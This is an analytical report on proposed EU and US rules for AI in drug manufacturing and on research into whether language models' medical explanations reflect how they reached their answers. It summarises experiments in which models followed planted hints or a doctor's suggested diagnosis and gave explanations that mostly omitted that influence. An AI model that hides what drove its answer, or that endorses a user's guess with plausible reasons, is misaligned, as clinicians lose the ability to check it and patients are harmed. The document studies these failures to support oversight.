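Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover models that advise a person who makes the decision. If a factory has tested such a model less thoroughly because a person is involved, the factory must describe that person's responsibility, keep records and monitor the person's performance "like any other manual process". Depending on the risk, someone may have to review or test every output. Bhandari describes this as less testing in exchange for more supervision of the reviewer, and considers the supervision harder because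 most teams have little practice at showing that a person reviews consistently.

The monitoring matters because the inspector may have to make up for defects the model misses. Suppose the old manual inspection caught 88 of every 100 defective vials and the new model catches 80. An inspector who checks every vial must find 8 of the 20 the model misses to match the old standard. If the inspector comes to trust the model and finds only 4, the total falls to 84. The factory could discover this by mixing vials with known defects into the inspector's work. The draft doesn't mention automation bias, but this kind of monitoring would help reveal it.

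ISPE objected that reviewing every output could discourage companies from using machine learning. It suggested that automated monitoring could flag unusual results for experts. It also suggested that the level of review should depend on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model. That would save time, but the monitoring would also need testing, since it could miss errors that look normal.

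Drapeau proposes more specific tests for reviewers. A company would approve a person to work with one version of one system on one task, and would reassess the person if the version, system or task changed. The test would measure whether the reviewer can spot known kinds of failure, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. Such a test is more demanding than a course on the risks of AI, and it addresses the problem found in the experiments with wrong advice.

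### The exclusion of language models

Under the draft, factories should not use generative AI, including large language models, in critical applications. The same applies to models that keep learning in use and models that can give different outputs for the same input. Factories may use generative AI for other work, as long as qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

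Under the draft, a factory could not use a language model for a critical decision even if the model made fewer errors than the staff it replaced. This is the closest the draft comes to a double standard. Drapeau points out that people also respond differently to the same information on different days, and that drug factories manage this through training, procedures and monitoring.

Drapeau also gives reasons for caution that are unrelated to a lower tolerance for error. A company that buys access to a language model usually cannot prove that its test documents were absent from the training data. The supplier may change the model without the company noticing. A high probability for a sequence of words does not mean that the statement is true, so an "undecided" threshold is unreliable. The model's written account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so section 8 would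 be difficult to apply.

Those are good reasons to demand more evidence, but not to exclude every language model. A company could train its own model on known documents, freeze it and set it to always choose the most probable next word, which would make its output nearly repeatable. The draft would still exclude that model, regardless of its test results.

ISPE asked EMA to allow advanced models where a company has evaluated them rigorously and can justify the risk. It also argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude, and that the draft does not define "direct impact", the phrase the division depends on.

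### The consultation and the final text

EMA (2026) reported at a February meeting that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. At the same meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow language models in critical uses. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported in April that EMA had finished reviewing the comments and that many of them opposed a categorical ban on specific technologies.

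In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, described the choice the drafters faced. They could base the rules on whether a model was deterministic, or on its impact on patients and products and how a company could reduce the risks.

EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open session on the first day and a closed meeting of the drafters on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts. Several are about guardrails, which are controls that prevent or contain a model's errors. EMA asked whether these controls can reliably stop fabricated data, what human oversight they would still need, and whether some critical decisions are too risky for any combination of safeguards.

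EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations as leads for all six topics, although EMA had also invited academics and regulators. The pressure on the drafters recorded in these documents came mainly from companies that wanted looser rules on language models, rather than from public demand for stricter ones.

The final text is late. In February EMA expected to publish it by the end of 2026, and *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending it to the Commission. By June EMA expected to publish it in early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026). Pharmaceutical Online confirmed on 4 November that the annex was still a consultation draft, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Section 8 and the exclusion of language models may therefore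 change.

### The FDA's approach to AI in drug manufacturing

The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that produces evidence for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. As Drapeau explains, it asks whether a model's output is credible for a defined purpose, not whether the model is valid in general. The assessment has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
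2. Define the context of use, including the model's role and any other evidence.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

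If a factory's model alone decides whether vials contain particles, a mistake could send a dangerous product to patients, so the factory needs strong evidence that the model works. If inspectors also examine every vial, the decision relies less on the model and the factory may need less evidence. ISPE recommended that EMA consider a graduated approach like this one.

The FDA has also acted against a company that relied on AI too much. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter of 2 April, concerns a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records, and had not adequately reviewed them. The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which the law requires. When inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent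 had never mentioned it.

The AI was only one of many problems. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It had already stopped production when the FDA sent the letter. The case is poor evidence of how much harm the AI caused, because a company with these habits might have broken the rules without AI.

According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that earlier letters dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device. A lawyer interviewed in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) said the action does not mean the FDA opposes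 AI.

The FDA did not forbid the company from using AI agents or ask how the agents had produced the documents. If production resumes, an authorised member of the company's quality unit must review and clear any AI output used to meet manufacturing rules. The European draft may be stricter. Because drug specifications affect product quality, it might not allow a factory to use a language model to write them at all.

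The FDA's remedy depends on the reviewer's knowledge. The AI agent failed to mention process validation, and an explanation of the documents it did write would not necessarily have revealed the omission. A reviewer could find it only by comparing the documents with the regulations or by already knowing what the law required.

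## Language models that explain their own medical answers

The draft European rules would keep large language models out of critical work in drug factories, but doctors and patients already ask these models for medical advice. The model that gives a diagnosis usually also writes the explanation, in fluent medical prose, so nobody has to draw a heat map or calculate feature shares.

### How the explanation is produced

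A language model generates text one short piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far. If it writes that a patient has pneumonia because an X-ray report mentions a shadow on the lung, it has generated both the diagnosis and the reason in this way. Unlike MYCIN, which could print the rules behind its advice because it kept a record of them, a language model keeps no record in words of how it reached the diagnosis. The reason it gives may or may not match the calculation that led to the diagnosis.

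Reasons that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its steps first, so they can influence the answer, but it may still depend on something the steps leave out. Users also may not see the steps in full. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products show a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing".

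### Removing a cited fact

Researchers can test a written explanation much as they test a heat map, by removing a fact the model cites and checking whether its answer changes.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) give the example of a question about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had taken lithium during pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini had to choose the most likely further finding. It chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which is typical of DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause such defects. The model cited five concepts, and the researchers removed them one at a time.

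| Cited concept | Answer after removal |
| --- | --- |
| Facial defects | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the explanation scored 3/5, or 0.60.

That score is too high. DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands are conclusions, and neither appears in the case as printed in the paper. The team could not have removed them from the girl's description, so something else must have changed those answers. The score is one in three if we count only the three facts in the case.

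The test can also be too harsh. The model may have considered the facial defects even if its answer stays the same without them, because the heart defect alone may be enough to suggest DiGeorge syndrome. A doctor who weighed both might also give the same diagnosis if one were removed.

### Accuracy and consistency as poor substitutes

Bolla and colleagues ran this test on six models with 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was lowest for symptoms (19.2% of 156 cited concepts) and highest for anatomy (31.8% of 170). They advise doctors to be especially careful with explanations that rest on symptoms. But a case often lists several symptoms that support the same answer, so removing one may matter less than removing a single decisive anatomical finding.

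The team also reworded each question without changing its medical content and, separately, asked each model the same question ten times. Subtracting the published stability figures from 100% shows roughly how often answers changed even though the medical content had not.

| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed: cited concept removed | Answer changed: question reworded | Answer changed: same question repeated |
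| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma | 87% | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 82% | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For MiniMax, GLM and OpenBioLLM, rewording a question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited. Bolla and colleagues did not subtract this general instability from the models' scores, so these three scores may reflect little more than that. The results for MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1 are more convincing, because removing a concept changed their answers more than twice as often as rewording did.

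Instability may also explain the paper's most surprising result, that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), and less when a model answered consistently. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then add medical language. That may be true, but a model that is close to guessing will often be wrong and will often change its answer whatever is removed, which makes the concepts it cites seem to matter more. In an easy case with several clues, removing one is less likely to change the answer, so the cited concepts seem to matter less.

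The study therefore supports the claim that accuracy and consistency cannot replace a test of faithfulness, but not the stronger claim that right answers have worse explanations. MedGemma had the best exam result and gave the same answer in 96% of repeated runs, yet more than three-quarters of the concepts it cited made no difference when removed. A hospital that knew only the model's exam result and consistency could not tell which of its explanations to doubt.

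Agreement between models is no better a guide. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Differences in wording probably explain some of that gap, since even a single model's cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13% between runs.

### Adding a misleading hint

In a second kind of test, researchers add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer and the explanation does not mention it, the explanation has left out a known cause of the answer.

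Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added lines such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, from between 86% and 92% without the hints. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

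A doctor can give such a hint by accident. Suppose a doctor types, "I think this is migraine. Do you agree?" The model agrees and lists sound medical reasons, and the doctor takes this for an independent second opinion. If the doctor's suggestion produced the answer, the answer adds nothing to what the doctor already thought, and the explanation gives no sign of this.

Afolabi and colleagues also ran a removal test. Each step of an explanation had to quote the exam question, so they could black out the words that step relied on. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. They add that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they made right ones wrong, but that comparison relies on the 8 to 14 questions each model originally got wrong. Across all the questions, accuracy fell slightly.

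Research outside medicine has produced similar findings. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 39% of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful explanations even for realistic questions with no planted hint, at rates that varied widely between models. However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering disclosed the influence of hints significantly more often than other models did.

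### Measures that disagree

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 varies between studies. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% rather than 39%, and suggests three reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of what counts as mentioning a hint.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how the definition of faithfulness affects the measured rate. He applied three automated methods to the same reasoning from 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A search for telltale phrases rated 74.4% of the texts faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to catch what the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. A stricter method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer, rated 69.7% faithful.

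The judges disagreed most about hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion. A model might mention such a hint without presenting it as a reason, for example by writing "The professor suggested B," then listing other reasons and choosing B. The panel rated 97.3% of the texts with these hints faithful, while Claude rated 53.9% faithful. The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude.

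Removal tests can conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues describe one measure that removes the cited facts and another that keeps only those facts. They discuss scores and selected passages, but written explanations that cite facts have the same problem. Suppose a patient has a fever, and an X-ray report and a CT report both describe the same shadow on the lung. A model is 90% confident that the patient has pneumonia. One explanation cites the X-ray and another cites the fever.

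| Cited fact | Confidence with only that fact | Confidence without that fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray report | 50% | 80% |
| Fever | 20% | 60% |

The X-ray alone supports the diagnosis better than the fever alone, so the explanation that cites the X-ray scores higher when the test keeps only the cited fact. But removing the X-ray barely lowers the model's confidence, because the CT report contains the same information, so the explanation that cites the fever scores higher on the removal test. Neither result is a mistake, since the first test measures how well a fact supports the diagnosis by itself and the second measures how much the model's confidence drops without it.

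Some measures of faithfulness may fail. One measure in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) was how much a model's answers shifted when researchers removed its written reasoning. The shift should have been larger for the more faithful of two models, but it was smaller.

A rule that required "faithful" explanations would therefore have to specify how to test them. For explanations that cite facts about a patient, it could specify which facts to remove, how many times to repeat each question, and how much more often the answer must change after a fact is removed than after harmless rewording. For hidden influences, it would need to provide a set of hints and define what counts as disclosing them. The US review criterion refers only to the "basis" for a recommendation and specifies neither test.

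### What written reasons do to doctors and patients

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of an explanation matters. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of four groups. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing in the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The first group worked without AI. The second saw GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, the third saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, and the fourth saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

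| Help from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to +11.8 | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 | −4.0 to +9.0 | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | +5.3 to +19.2 | 30.4% |

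Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, 7.2 points more than the answer alone (p = 0.040). Radiologists followed wrong advice equally often in these two conditions (last column), which does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors. It seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept right answers, at least compared with answers whose brief explanation was wrong.

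Part of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only an answer, and one extra correct case can add up to 5 points to a radiologist's score. In the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the answer alone, but the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so some benefit from the reasoning itself is plausible.

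The ranked-list result should concern regulators. The FDA's 2022 guidance associated automation bias with software that offers a single answer, but these radiologists were most likely to follow wrong advice when it came at the top of a list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses. The advice was wrong in only a few cases, and those cases differed between formats, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

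People without medical training are easier to sway. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. A separate image model made the prediction, and some participants also saw reasons for it written by the language model GPT-4V. Correct predictions raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points with the written reasons and 8.6 without them, while wrong predictions lowered it by 21.1 points with the reasons and 14.6 without.

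The break-even calculation for the Michigan pneumonia models also applies here. With written reasons, the tool stops helping when it is wrong in 13.4 / (13.4 + 21.1), or 39%, of cases, compared with 37% without them. The two thresholds are almost the same, so the reasons made people follow the tool more without making them much better at telling when to follow it. The tool still helped participants overall because it was wrong in only one case in six.

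In the same study, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease without a list of options. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best with the prediction alone, and that written reasons improved their accuracy least. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, although they deferred to it more if they saw its answer before forming their own. This is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because the doctors' first diagnosis without help was right only 11.5% of the time, which left few correct answers for wrong advice to change.

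*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 14.0 points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others. The trial shows that wrong advice can impair doctors' reasoning, but because it did not vary the explanations, we can't tell from it whether the explanations made the effect worse.

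### Displayed reasoning and deference

Lack and colleagues propose an explanation for why displayed reasoning might make people defer. Phrases such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection" resemble human thought, so the system seems capable of taking over a judgement. This alone does not make people rely on it, since many people can reason but few are qualified to choose a drug dose. People defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, and decades of claims about superior machines encourage that belief.

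They add that a user may then generalise too far, because a model that explains one diagnosis well may seem competent at related tasks that nobody has tested. They also argue that faithful explanations would not solve the problem, because a doctor may still accept a wrong answer that the model explains faithfully. They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons meant for users, and relying on clinical studies of whether a tool improves care.

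The paper contains no experiment, and its recommendation goes further than the evidence. The public's response to skin images fits the argument, but the radiologists did at least as well with step-by-step reasoning as with an answer alone. Removing the reasoning would also frustrate doctors who want it. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) finds that doctors' doubts about language models often come from not seeing the evidence behind a diagnosis. Lack and colleagues' point about clinical studies is stronger, since a study can measure whether patients do better even if nobody knows how faithful the explanations are.

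### Checking the claims against the record

The main defence of the US exemption is that a doctor can check the advice instead of the software. The same argument applies to a language model's explanations. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, as long as the doctor confirms each claim against the patient's record.

Suppose a language model advises stopping the diabetes drug metformin because the patient's kidney function, measured as eGFR, has fallen to 24. The doctor finds the result in the record and knows that guidelines advise against metformin below 30. The advice is sound even if the model produced it for some other reason, and the explanation has saved the doctor time by pointing to the right test.

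This works because the claim is specific, the record can confirm it, and a known rule connects it to the advice. It fails when the explanation leaves out something important. Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department an hour after his chest pain began. A model recommends sending him home and writes that his heart tracing and his troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, are both normal. A doctor who checks only these claims will find nothing wrong, because both match the record. But troponin can take several hours to rise after a heart attack, so the man needs a second test. To catch the error, the doctor has to ask what is missing, which means assessing the patient independently.

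As with risk scores, checking an explanation against the patient's record fails when the record cannot show whether a claim is true, such as a statement that a combination of minor symptoms makes cancer "unlikely". It also does not help people who need to know what the model relied on, such as a patient contesting a refusal or an engineer looking for a shortcut the model has learned.

Doctors may misjudge evidence even when they can check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and the guideline or textbook passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though part of the gain may have come from looking at the questions a second time.

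Before giving a final answer, the doctors had to rate whether each passage supported the model's answer. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors who found no supporting passage kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a passage supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support. Still, the doctors had the text in front of them, with the relevant sentences highlighted. A passage about the right disease could look like support without establishing the answer.

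Doctors can verify a blood result in a patient's record more easily than a textbook passage, so they might do better with claims about the record. They would still have to judge whether an accurate claim supports the recommendation. The troponin result, for example, was accurate but did not support the recommendation.
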